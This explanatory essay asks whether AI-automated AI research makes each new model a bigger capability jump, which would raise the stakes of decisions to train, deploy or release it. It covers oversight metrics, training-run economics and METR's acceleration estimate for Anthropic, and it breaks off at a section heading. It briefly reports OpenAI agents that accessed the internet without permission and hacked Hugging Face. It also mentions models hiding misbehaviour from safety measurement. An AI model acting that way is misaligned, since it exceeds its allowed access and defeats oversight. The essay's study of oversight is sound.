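# How faster automated AI research raises the stakes of each decision to build or release a model

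## What is the argument, and which decisions does it concern?

Companies that build large AI models now use those models to help build the next ones. AI systems write code, run experiments and analyse results, some of it with little human help. AI research automation means using AI to do some or all of the work of developing AI. It may make AI improve faster, and much of the debate about it concerns whether laws, safety research and ordinary institutions can keep up. A narrower argument concerns individual decisions. If AI improves faster, the next model a company trains may be a bigger advance over its last one than new models are today. Deciding to train, use or release that model would then carry more risk, and more benefit, than the same decision does now.

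In two sentences of *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) argue that faster progress could raise the stakes of individual research decisions. For example, the decision to develop the next model might bring "much larger capability jumps" than it does now. A capability jump is the difference in measured capability between a developer's new model and its previous one. The authors, most of them connected with the AI governance institute GovAI, list this among several reasons why AI research may come to need more oversight, but they do not estimate how large the jumps might become.

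Concern about sudden gains predates this argument. According to Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself*, OpenAI warned in its 2023 Preparedness Framework, a policy for assessing the risks of new models, that a self-improving system could bring a "concentrated burst of capability gains" too fast for people to anticipate. Tom Davidson of the nonprofit Forethought Research told the same outlet that caution matters most during the period when the most extreme risks emerge. Both warnings are about calendar time, while the newer argument is about how much capability models gain between decisions. A year holds only so many points at which somebody can still say no, and faster progress may mean larger gains from one to the next.

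### Six premises

Spelled out, the argument runs as follows.

1. AI systems do a growing share of AI research.
2. Capabilities therefore advance faster.
3. The interval between a model and its successor does not shrink in proportion.
4. The jump from one model to the next therefore grows.
5. A larger jump puts more at risk in each decision about a model.
6. Decisions that put more at risk deserve stronger review beforehand.

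Any of these can fail separately, but the first has the firmest support. In March 2026, AI did 1% of Anthropic's research and development work on its own, with only high-level human supervision. By August, the share was 26%. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) includes these company figures. It is a September follow-up with co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and several universities.

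It is less certain that automating research would speed up progress. Even if AI took over most research tasks, one remaining human activity, such as setting the overall direction, could still hold everything back. The September paper lists four frictions: diminishing returns to research, limits on computing power and data, tasks that resist automation, and processes that take time. It suggests that automation could overcome all four, but calls the evidence preliminary and mixed. Progress can also speed up for other reasons. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, found that the best score on its capability index began rising almost twice as fast in April 2024. This was well before AI did much of the research, but around the time developers turned to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

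Premise 3 is the easiest to overlook. Chan and colleagues note in the follow-up that a training run can take three months or more, and that long runs could limit the pace of progress even while the gap between generations grows. That would keep the interval from collapsing. But a developer can get around this by training an existing model further or by finding methods that reach a given capability sooner. If developers use their extra speed to produce models more often, they will make more decisions a year, and none of them need be larger. The follow-up describes an "unprecedentedly rapid series of decisions to train and deploy" ever more capable systems, which fits many quick decisions at least as well as a few big ones. The difference matters because frequent decisions use up reviewers' time, while large ones each need a deeper review.

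A jump is the rate of progress multiplied by the interval, so premise 4 follows from premises 2 and 3, provided the gains arrive with new models and not through updates to old ones.

Whether a larger jump is also a riskier one depends on what the new model can do. Chan and colleagues imagine AI getting better at forecasting attacks faster than it gets better at helping people build weapons, which would give society stronger defences at every level of danger. They also give a reason to expect the opposite, which is that automated research may speed up safety less than capability because safety is harder to measure, especially if models hide misbehaviour. The last premise is partly a value judgement, because review delays benefits as well as harms. Review also helps only if reviewers can find problems and act on them.

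If automation does not speed up progress, little of the argument remains. If progress does speed up but the intervals between models shrink in proportion, the added risk over a year can be just as large, but it is spread over more decisions. That would still be a reason for oversight, but not for treating the decision about the next model as unusually important.

### How developers make a model, and where the decisions fall

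Training a frontier model, one of the most capable of its time, starts with pretraining, in which the developer adjusts the model to predict each next piece of a very large quantity of text. This takes months of planning and dedicated hardware. Next comes reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to good results. Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that this stage teaches models to solve science problems, write code, and act as helpful and honest assistants.

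The developer also tests the model for dangerous abilities and for tendencies such as deception or sabotage. Staff and research agents inside the company start using it, which is called internal deployment. The developer then releases it to customers. The order isn't strict, since developers test during training and often use a model internally for some time before release.

The argument concerns four decisions: starting a training run, continuing it, using the model internally, and releasing it.

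At the start, reviewers have the least to go on because the model does not exist yet, so they have to rely on forecasts. Kaplan writes that developers can predict how strong a model will be in general after pretraining. Particular abilities are harder to predict. In a passage quoted in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, expects the coming models to have transformative new capabilities but does not know which, and adds that "we may not be testing for them today".

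The decision to continue usually goes unnoticed. It became visible at OpenAI in the summer of 2026, after roughly 1,200 of the company's internal agents, working on a cybersecurity test, accessed the internet without permission and hacked into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the company paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment while it secured its research systems. Some work then resumed under tighter controls, and some stayed on hold. In August, OpenAI added further restrictions after early evidence that the Astra model might have critical cyber capabilities. Computing power for Astra-class training fell by another 59% in a week, but researchers moved much of it to other models, which offset about 85% of the drop. Deciding to stop training one model is therefore a much smaller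 step than deciding to stop research.

Internal use deserves more attention than it would get if AI were an ordinary product, because a model that joins the research effort helps build its successor. The decision to use a model internally therefore feeds back into the first premise, and it can come well before release. A chart of engineers' output in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* marks internal access to Claude Mythos Preview and its release as separate events. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, point out that recent high-profile incidents involved models that companies had not released, and that rules that apply only at public release do not cover such cases.

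Release extends access to customers, including some who want to misuse the model. It is the decision that outsiders can see, and the one for which the developer should have the most evidence. By then, however, the model may already have spent months working on the next model.

People still make all four choices. OpenAI states that its staff decide whether to scale, pause or deploy systems, and according to its records, high-level planning makes up very little of what its coding agents write. Anthropic reports that its models are much worse than skilled people at choosing goals.

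### Measuring the distance between two models

To call one jump larger than another, one needs a scale. Researchers use several, and they can disagree about the same pair of models.

Effective compute measures the inputs to a model as the computing power used in training multiplied by the efficiency of the training methods. If a developer trains a new model with three times the computing power of the last, using methods twice as efficient, effective compute rises sixfold, although the developer's hardware bill reflects only the increase in computing power.

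The efficiency part comes from algorithmic progress, meaning better methods that give the same capability for less computing power. If a fixed test score takes half as much computing power this year as last year, efficiency has doubled. Chan and colleagues propose tracking this, and they acknowledge its pitfalls. A method's advantage can depend on scale. They cite a comparison in which transformers, the design behind current models, were 6.3 times as efficient as an older type of network in small training runs and 26 times as efficient in runs thirty times larger. Efficiency also doesn't measure the highest score that can be reached. The computing power needed to score 50% on a test could fall every year while the best score anyone achieves stays at 75%.

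A capability index measures results instead. It combines many benchmarks, or standard tests, into a single scale, so that researchers can compare models that took different tests. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, Epoch AI scored OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150.0 in August 2025 and GPT-5.2 Pro at 155.1 that December, a jump of about five points in four months. Using GPT-5 Pro, which scored 150.3 in October, as the predecessor halves the interval but hardly changes the jump. The scores are also uncertain. Epoch's range for GPT-5.2 Pro runs from 153.0 to 157.2, which is nearly as wide as the jump.

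Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts unseen text after the first stage of training, so lower is better. Models read text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. A model that always gave the right token a probability of 0.5 would have a loss of 0.69, using natural logarithms. Its perplexity, another way to express the loss, would be 2, as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens each time. If the probability rose to 0.55, the loss would fall to 0.60 and the perplexity to about 1.8.

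Real changes in loss are often small in absolute terms. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) examines the losses OpenAI published for 13 of its models, all tested on the same sample of the company's own code. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards. Comparing losses between companies is harder. Davidmanheim explains that Anthropic splits text into more tokens per word than OpenAI does, which lowers its loss per token, so a naive comparison would be misleading.

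Pretraining loss also doesn't measure anything that reinforcement learning adds. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives the clearest example. OpenAI's GPT-4o and its later reasoning model o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss, but o3's capability score was 149, 22 points higher than GPT-4o's 127. A reviewer who looked only at the decision to start pretraining would have missed most of that gain. The risk can enter at the second stage, when the developer decides to continue training.

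### The oversight gap

Chan and colleagues fit their claim about stakes into a wider account of oversight. They define overseeing AI research as understanding the process and exercising informed control over it, for example by checking AI-written code for errors. Oversight demand is how much oversight the research needs, and the oversight gap is the difference between that demand and the oversight that actually takes place. They use a separate term, oversight capacity, for the available expertise, staff and tools, because a company can have capacity it doesn't use. They don't specify the right amount of oversight, because people weigh safety against cost and productivity differently. They ask instead whether automation widens or narrows the gap.

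Automated AI research could raise demand for review in three ways. AI systems may make more errors than people do. They also produce more work per day, all of which may need checking. By mid-August 2026, agents at OpenAI were putting in 3.1 workdays of effort for every human workday. Finally, individual decisions may matter more. One can think of expected harm as the number of decisions, times the chance that a decision is bad, times the damage a bad one does, and each effect raises a different factor. More reviewers can cope with volume, and more reliable systems reduce errors, but neither lowers the stakes of the decision to train the next model.

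Meanwhile, the capacity for oversight could shrink. Automated research may produce results that people struggle to follow, companies may employ fewer researchers, and those who remain may lose the detailed knowledge they need to spot mistakes. There are already signs of this. Bodkin and colleagues quote the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam, who wrote that he barely looks at raw code any more.

There are also substantial reasons to think automation might narrow the gap. Researchers who no longer write routine code could spend that time on oversight, though they could equally spend it making models more capable. AI systems leave extensive logs and written reasoning, so an auditor can reconstruct their work more fully than a human colleague's. Companies can monitor AI agents constantly, which few employees would accept. Automated reviewers may be cheaper or better than human ones, and capable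 systems may make fewer mistakes. When Anthropic ran its AI reviewer over past code changes, it concluded that the tool would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on its Claude website before they reached users.

All six premises could therefore be true and the oversight gap could still close, if oversight improved faster than the stakes rose. Catching bugs in code is weak evidence that oversight will improve that fast, because no test suite can settle whether to train or release a model.

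### Metrics for decisions and their results

The March paper mainly proposes 14 metrics that would show which way things are going. Two of them are most directly relevant to consequential decisions.

One is a survey about AI's role in high-stakes decisions, such as launching or scaling up a training run, dividing computing power between teams, and deploying a model. For each decision, staff would record whether AI had generated the options, supplied the analysis, drafted the memo, made a recommendation that people adopted largely unchanged, or raised a concern that changed the outcome. They would also rate how crucial the AI's involvement was and describe how people oversaw it. The answers would not show whether the decisions were good. Chan and colleagues suggest adding the questions to existing sign-off procedures. They expect companies to treat the answers as highly sensitive and warn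 that researchers may understate AI's role to protect their reputations.

The other looks back at results. A company would sample AI-generated work, including code changes, analyses of experiments and logs of how a training run was monitored. For each item, it would record who or what had reviewed it, any defects found, how serious they were and when they were found. If defects became more common while the level of review stayed the same, the need for oversight would be rising. This works best for code, because experts may disagree about what counts as a defect in a research finding, and a real one may take years to surface.

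According to the paper, an increase in both AI involvement in major decisions and defects in AI-generated work could be a serious warning. Another metric, a list of what AI systems are allowed to do without human approval, would show whether the decision to start a training run had passed to an AI.

Bodkin and colleagues object that such metrics lag behind events and have no threshold, so nobody knows what value should make a company stop. Chan and colleagues concede the lag, writing that the time to intervene may have largely passed before many of the numbers look alarming. The argument about jumps faces a further difficulty, because none of the 14 metrics directly measures how far a new model exceeds its predecessor. A company could work that out from the listed benchmark results and efficiency figures, but only by comparing them model by model, and the proposed efficiency metric tracks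 change from year to year.

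## When does faster research make each new model a bigger jump?

How far a new model exceeds the last one depends on how fast capabilities advance and how long the developer waits between models:

jump = rate of progress × interval

The rate has to be in logarithms because effective compute grows by multiplying. If it grows by a factor G each year, the rate g is the natural logarithm of G, and a model that arrives T years after its predecessor has e^(gT), or G^T, times as much effective compute. On this scale, jumps are equal when their ratios are equal. *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) illustrates accelerating growth with world population, which doubled from about 1.6 billion to 3.2 billion between 1900 and 1960 and doubled again by 2000. The two doublings were the same size in logarithms, although the second added twice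 as many people in two-thirds of the time.

Faster research therefore makes jumps larger only if the interval shrinks by less than the rate grows.

The formula gives a jump in effective compute, which is an input to capability. Converting this to a jump in capability requires also assuming that each tenfold increase in effective compute adds about the same number of points to a capability index.

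### A worked example

Suppose the computing power used to train frontier models grows 4× a year, and algorithmic progress makes each unit of it 3× as productive every year. Effective compute then grows 12× a year. If a developer produces a model every six months, each model has √12, or about 3.5×, the effective compute of the one before.

Suppose AI research automation triples the speed of algorithmic progress, so that one year brings what used to take three. Algorithms then improve 3 × 3 × 3 = 27× a year. Computing power still grows 4× a year, because we assume that chip factories and data centres are built no faster than before.

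| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power, growth per year | 4× | 4× |
| Algorithmic progress per year | 3× | 27× |
| Effective compute, growth per year | 12× | 108× |
| Rate (natural logarithm) | 2.48 | 4.68 |
| Jump after six months | 3.5× | 10.4× |
| Interval that gives a 3.5× jump | 6 months | 3.2 months |

The overall speed-up is the ratio of the two rates, about 1.9. It is well below three because only one of the two sources of growth got faster. If the developer still spends six months on each model, the jump grows from 3.5× to about 10×. To keep it at 3.5×, the developer would have to cut the interval to 3.2 months. Cutting it to 4.5 months would give a jump of 5.8×, still larger than before, even though models would arrive sooner.

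These round numbers are close to current estimates. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) cites an Epoch AI estimate that training compute grows 4× to 5× a year. A November 2026 item in Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that overall compute capacity grew more slowly, at 2.6× in a year. If training compute grew only that fast, growth in effective compute would rise from 7.8× a year to about 70×, and the overall speed-up would be slightly larger, at 2.1, because algorithms would account for more of the total growth.

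*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares three estimates of how fast algorithms improve. Epoch AI found that the computing power needed for a given performance halves about every eight months, a 2.8× improvement each year. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guessed about 4× a year, and a 2025 paper by Gundlach and colleagues estimated about 3×.

A more recent measurement is lower. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models using combinations of the published methods and public datasets from each year between 2019 and 2025. Better data improved efficiency 12-fold, and better model designs improved it 3.7-fold. Together, these gains come to about 44× in six years, or only 1.9× a year. But even the largest of these runs were far smaller than frontier training runs, and some methods give larger gains at larger scale. Forethought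 estimates that total effective training compute has recently grown about 10× a year, close to the example's 12×.

An overall speed-up of 1.9 also has a precedent, since Epoch AI found an acceleration of about that size in its capability index starting in April 2024.

### Why developers might just train more often

In the example, the developer chooses the interval. Older theory about what a sensible developer would choose counts against the argument that faster research makes each new model a bigger jump.

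Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022), in *The longest training run*, asked how long a training run should last if chips and methods keep improving. Suppose a developer has a fixed sum to spend and wants a finished model by date T. If training starts at date S, it can last for T − S. A later start means better chips and better methods, but less time to use them. If chips and methods together improve at the logarithmic rate g, the effective compute that the run accumulates is proportional to

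e^(gS) × (T − S)

The derivative with respect to S is e^(gS) × [g(T − S) − 1], which is zero when T − S = 1/g, so the best run length is 1/g. Per unit of time, a short delay improves the equipment by a fraction g and uses up a fraction 1/(T − S) of the training time. Waiting therefore helps while more than 1/g remains before the deadline and hurts after that.

The best length for a training run depends on which improvements one counts. With the estimates available in 2022, it was about 3.6 years counting only better chips, 1.2 years counting better algorithms as well, and 6.5 months counting growing budgets too. Epoch AI later updated the estimate for chips and algorithms, using growth of 1.35× and 3× a year respectively, and got 8.6 months, with a range of 6.1 to 14.2. It left out growing budgets because developers can add newly bought chips to a run already under way. If algorithmic progress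 were three times as fast, as in the worked example, the same calculation would give 3.3 months.

Now let a developer train one model after another, each for the best length. Each run starts 1/g after the one before, and in that time chips and methods improve by a factor of

e^(g × 1/g) = e ≈ 2.7

Back-to-back runs of the best length differ by the same factor however fast progress is, because the rate cancels out. If all the growth in the worked example counts as a reason to wait, the best run lasts 4.8 months before the speed-up and 2.6 months after it, and the jump is 2.7× in both cases.

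This is the strongest objection to the argument. If developers behave this way, faster research leads them to train more often, the interval between models shrinks exactly in proportion, and each decision about a new model involves a step no bigger than before. Davidson and colleagues describe acceleration in much the same way, as capability increments of a fixed size, such as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4, each taking less time than the last.

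Developers can end up following the rule without having heard of it. Sevilla and colleagues point out that many companies start runs at different times, and that the company with the most compute-intensive model in any given quarter will be the one whose run came closest to the best length. Companies that train for much longer or shorter will fall behind. Several factors that the simple model leaves out would shorten the best length further. Uncertainty makes it unwise to tie up money in a long project. Companies that rent chips can wait until late and then train briefly on many of them. Long runs also break down. When Meta's engineers trained a model called OPT, they could not keep a cluster of 128 machines going for more than a day or two at a time.

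A version of the formula added in May 2026 lets a developer install new chips during a training run but not change its training method. The best run length is then 10.2 months, and the jump between back-to-back runs depends on the rate of algorithmic progress. Faster progress makes the jump smaller in this version, though. Tripling the rate shortens the best run to about 5.1 months and reduces the jump from about 4.8× to 3.5×.

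The rule sets a ceiling of 1/g, beyond which a developer gains nothing by training for longer, but developers may have other reasons to keep runs shorter. Faster research therefore pushes them to shorten runs only once it lowers the ceiling to the length of their existing runs. Estimates of run lengths disagree. Epoch AI found that frontier training runs have lengthened by about 1.4× a year since 2020 and would reach the ceiling around May 2027, which implies runs of roughly seven months by late 2026. A ceiling of 3.3 months would cut those in half. But outside estimates for the very largest runs are usually three to four months, according to *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), a post by a pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong. Developers with runs that short could keep them almost unchanged while research accelerated, so each new model would be a bigger jump.

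A training run also takes up only part of the time between models. In March 2025, Forethought estimated that frontier training runs last about three months, while frontier releases come one to two years apart. The factor of 2.7 applies only when a developer starts the next run as soon as the last one ends.

### What could keep intervals from shrinking

Suppose part of the interval takes a fixed amount of time whatever happens to research, while the rest shrinks in proportion to the speed-up. Call the fixed part F, the flexible part V and the overall speed-up s. The new interval is F + V/s, and progress during it runs at s times the old rate g. The jump, in logarithms, is therefore

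g × s × (F + V/s) = g × (sF + V)

When research runs s times faster, the fixed part of the interval contributes s times as much progress as before, while the flexible part contributes the same amount. Any fixed time therefore makes jumps grow, and a larger speed-up makes them grow more. If two of the six months in the worked example are fixed, the 1.9-fold speed-up cuts the interval to 4.1 months and raises the jump from 3.5× to 5×. With a fivefold speed-up, the interval would fall to 2.8 months and the jump would reach about 18×.

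So the argument can hold even if the intervals between models get shorter, but only if there is some step between one model and the next that faster research cannot shorten, and that the developer cannot skip or run in parallel with other work.

Testing may keep the interval between models from shrinking as research speeds up. A study of how people behave after a month of using a model takes a month. Staged releases, in which a small group of customers uses the model first, also take time that faster research doesn't shorten. So does outside review, which can even lengthen the interval.

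Data centres take a long time to build, and AI that writes code does little to speed up construction or connections to the power grid. If a developer times each generation of models to the opening of a new site, the time between generations depends on the construction schedule. But better methods can produce a stronger model on the chips a company already has, so construction determines the timing only for models that depend on sheer size. Epoch AI notes that developers can also spread a training run across several clusters.

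Some experiments take a long time because a method has to be tested in a large run, but there are also shortcuts here. OpenAI predicted certain properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power, and Forethought suggests that AI researchers could design better experiments and stop each one as soon as they had the important result. Even when these shortcuts don't help, slow experiments are a weak reason to expect bigger jumps. If they delay the discovery of better methods, they slow progress overall. Only a delay between finding an improvement and putting it into a model makes the jump larger.

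Training data raises the same issue. Developers now train models on text, demonstrations and software that people have produced. No such supply exists above human level, so AI systems would have to make the better data themselves. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* concludes that this would slow the acceleration without stopping it. That is mostly a claim about the rate of progress, but the interval between models could also lengthen if each one needed its own dataset first.

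Commercial timing could make each new model a smaller or a bigger jump. Models become outdated sooner when progress is fast, so Forethought expects developers to care more about finishing early and to accept much shorter training runs. *The Strategic Calculus of AI R&D Automation* gives a reason to expect bigger jumps. At present, combining many components into one system can take months of expert work, so most teams settle for modest improvements to what they have. If automation cuts those months to days, teams have less reason to make small refinements to a design with an obvious limit and can attempt more ambitious systems. This is an argument about incentives, and the essay has no data on what developers have done.

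A gain in training efficiency can give developers an equally good model for less money or a better one for the same money, and there is some evidence about which they prefer. Forethought cites GPT-3.5 Turbo as mostly an example of the first and GPT-4 as an example of the second, and observes that developers are generally much more excited by getting a better model.

Lastly, a developer can save up improvements for one large run. OpenAI may have done this unintentionally. According to gw, the company failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Around March 2026 it had a model code-named Spud, which OpenAI's Greg Brockman described as two years of research coming to fruition at once. gw estimates that GPT-6.2 followed five or six months later. gw considers this the leading explanation, though not a certain one, for the sharp bend that Cotra, Denain and Cunningham found in OpenAI's pretraining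 losses.

If it is right, a very large jump doesn't require research to speed up. Two years of progress at the worked example's original rate comes to 144×. The interval that matters is then the time since the developer last put its accumulated improvements into a model, which can be far longer than the time since its last release. One big jump is then also poor evidence that the next will be as big, because the accumulated improvements have been used up.

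### Does retraining hold back an acceleration?

If AI systems take over AI research completely, the rate of progress might keep rising, as better AI finds better methods, which produce better AI. Forethought calls this a software intelligence explosion when it happens through better software, without more chips. One objection is that each new generation of AI would need months of training before it could contribute to research.

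Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), published as a rough research note, tests the objection in two ways. The first, a short theoretical argument, measures acceleration by how many times software efficiency must double before the pace of progress doubles. Forethought's best guess, ignoring retraining, is about five, though it could be as low as two or more than ten. With retraining included, developers must also halve the time a training run takes to double the pace. They can do that by using one doubling of efficiency to train an equally smart model with half the computing power, in half the time, rather than to train a smarter one.

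Retraining therefore raises the number of doublings needed to double the pace of progress from five to six, so the acceleration takes about 20% longer. Retraining would matter much more if progress were about to explode anyway, because two doublings would be needed where one would have been enough. The calculation assumes that developers can spread training over enough chips at once, and Forethought acknowledges that the delay could be much longer if they can't.

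The second test is a spreadsheet model. It begins when AI has just automated all AI research and algorithms are doubling in efficiency every month, which Forethought takes to be about ten times today's pace. It then calculates how long software efficiency would take to become infinite, though real progress would hit some limit first. The table gives the time in months.

| Doublings needed to double the pace | Without retraining | With retraining, first run 100 days | With retraining, first run 30 days |
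|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 | 27 | 16 |
| 3 | 5 | 16 | 10 |
| 1.5 | 1.3 | 4.6 | 3.2 |

Here retraining makes the process two to three times as long, a much bigger delay than 20%. Given these figures, Forethought thinks an explosion in under ten months is unlikely unless training runs already take at most a month or developers find large gains that need no retraining.

The two tests differ because they make different assumptions about what happens before full automation. In the theory, automation arrives gradually and developers shorten their runs as research speeds up. In the spreadsheet, it arrives suddenly, while runs still take about as long as they do now.

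The difference between gradual and sudden speed-ups, which Forethought used to study delay, also determines whether jumps get bigger. In the gradual case, the whole cycle of research and training takes half as long each time the pace doubles, so the jump per cycle stays the same. This matches the longest-training-run result. In the sudden case, training runs are too long for the new pace. At one doubling a month, methods improve about tenfold during a 100-day run, compared with about 1.3× at today's pace. Shortening the run to 30 days would reduce that improvement to about 2×. Jumps are therefore likely to be largest just after an unexpected speed-up, before developers have reorganised their training around it.

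Even then, developers choose how to use efficiency gains. Forethought gives the example of a 30-fold gain in training efficiency when runs take two months. A developer could put the whole gain into a more powerful model, or it could get a smaller jump sooner by cutting the run to a third of its length and using the remaining tenfold gain for capability. Research also continues while a model trains, so by the time the run ends, the developer may have enough new methods to justify starting another.

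### Gains that need no new pretraining run

Developers can also improve a model they have already pretrained. They can give it more reinforcement learning, train it further on selected examples, write better instructions for it or connect it to tools. They can build scaffolding, which is software around the model that can, for instance, link several copies into an agent. They can also find ways to run the model with less compute, so that more copies can work at once. Forethought cites an analysis in which a single improvement of this kind often raised performance in a particular domain as much as increasing training compute more than fivefold would, and occasionally as much as increasing it about a hundredfold.

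Such gains can sustain a company's progress for years. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) concludes from OpenAI's published losses that pretraining differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. He writes that the company's progress over that period came almost entirely from post-training, the stages after pretraining, and from the move to reasoning models. The main exception was GPT-4.5, a larger model. Pretraining began to improve again with GPT-5.3. Lorica's example, the 22-point gap between GPT-4o and o3, comes from the period when pretraining was barely improving.

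OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), gives pretraining more credit, describing the other methods in *Perplexity and Intelligence* as mostly harnessing intelligence that comes from pretraining. The two views are compatible, since reinforcement learning might depend on what a model learned in pretraining and still take three years to make full use of it. But they suggest different futures. If later stages eventually exhaust what the model learned in pretraining, big advances will have to wait for new pretraining runs. Otherwise, a developer can keep improving a model week by week, without waiting months for a new pretraining run.

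They also make it hard to say what "the next model" is. METR, an independent evaluator, published a graph of Anthropic models' scores on the company's internal capability index. Another pseudonymous LessWrong writer noticed in *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) that two of the unnamed models on the graph had the same dates as public ones, and took each pair to be checkpoints, or saved versions, of the same pretrained model. The scores in each pair differed by 1.6 or 1.7 points, which is about three weeks of progress at the index's rate of 29 points a year.

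Two valid ways of counting new models can give opposite answers about whether jumps are growing. One is to count every checkpoint, which gives tiny jumps a few weeks apart. The other is to count only models with substantially better pretraining, which gives almost none at OpenAI between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although users saw enormous changes in that time.

For decisions about training and release, the size of a jump is best measured from the last time somebody examined the system and could have stopped it. Suppose a company updates a model every month and progress is equivalent to a 12× increase in effective compute per year. Each update is then equivalent to an increase of only about 1.23×. If the company skips reviews because each update seems too small to need one, the twelve updates will have multiplied to 12× after a year.

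## How much is AI already speeding up AI research?

The worked example assumed an overall speed-up of 1.9. The main calculation in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives the same number. More broadly, METR judges that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025 on well-specified tasks, which have a clear goal and a result that someone can grade.

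### What METR could examine

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's work on the estimate lasted from August 12 to October 29, 2026, and took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. The team held about 15 interviews with Anthropic employees and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) quotes a longer list of evidence that includes measurements from pretraining and reinforcement learning, Anthropic's own analyses of the speed-up, and forecasts for a future model.

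*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR received the unreleased models' benchmark scores and the date each model became available to most Anthropic employees. METR did not try the models itself or ask to. The dates put each model on the timeline from when it could start helping with research, even if the company never released it.

Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR takes no payment for such work and relies on donations. Anthropic did give METR free use of its models, mostly for analysing the data. One member of the METR team had also discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer. A colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work.

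### The trend before and after October 2025

The public part of the case relies on AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Bot Mutiny reports that, in METR's main analysis, scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. The index now climbs by about 29 points a year, which implies an earlier rate of about 15.

The 95% confidence interval, 1.5 to 2.8, covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. It doesn't account for the choice of which models to include or for the design of the index. Building an index requires inferring how much harder one task is than another, and a different assumption about this stretches or compresses the top of the scale. When METR varied its assumptions about task difficulty, the estimate ranged from 1.1, which is hardly any acceleration, to 2.9. Brinsa reports that most of the alternative assumptions fit the data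 about equally well. The best models also get most of the benchmark questions right, so fewer tasks remain that distinguish strong models from one another.

Including models from all developers lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR says this may be because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other companies do.

If Anthropic had an unusually slow stretch before late 2025, a return to normal would also look like an acceleration. Or progress may have taken a single step up and then continued at the old rate. Mowshowitz writes that the released models alone could support this reading, with the step at Claude Mythos Preview. Once METR added newer internal models, that reading became harder to defend, and the estimate rose from about 1.7 to 1.9. The difference matters for the argument about jumps because a single step would mean that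 one model was an unusually big advance, while a lasting change in the rate would make every later jump bigger unless Anthropic shortened the intervals between models.

METR based its final figure of about 2 on the index and other evidence. Most of the team agreed on it, but METR wrote that it would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3.

Anthropic's own estimates also rose during 2026. In April the company described AI's contribution as "well short of" doubling its overall pace. In August it said publicly that AI was making research significantly faster, but not yet by a factor of 2. According to Brinsa, the private version of the August report put the central estimate just below 2, and METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of its leading indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the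 company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Mowshowitz notes that Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year.

### How much of the acceleration comes from AI?

METR's best guess is that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If the overall pace has doubled, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.8 times the old rate. METR calls its guess substantially uncertain, and Anthropic's staff disagreed among themselves about AI's share.

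Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Other factors probably played a large role in late 2025, when the trend first steepened. One researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor. Another said that coding up a single idea used to take a day or two, so some experiments never happened, but that with AI the researchers now test many more ideas.

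In these examples, AI helps people do research. METR found that AI cannot yet contribute very significantly to the most important parts of model training entirely on its own, though researchers described "signs of life."

### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the assessment, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR kept control of its conclusions and the right to disclose where redactions mattered. It lists what it saw but could not describe, including key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Because of these redactions, outsiders cannot check where or how thoroughly METR looked before reporting that it found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

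Anthropic said it made the redactions because the information could help other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its scaling policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, and wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. METR wrote that readers have to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". It also disclosed that it could lose future access to companies if it criticised redactions, which gives it some reason to soften its criticism. Midway through the project, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides computing power between safety and capabilities, before METR had reached any conclusion.

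The redactions weaken some findings more than others. Outsiders can examine the AECI trend and argue about the fit, but they have little way of testing the 80% figure because Anthropic removed METR's reasons for it.

### Why the researchers must be going much more than twice as fast

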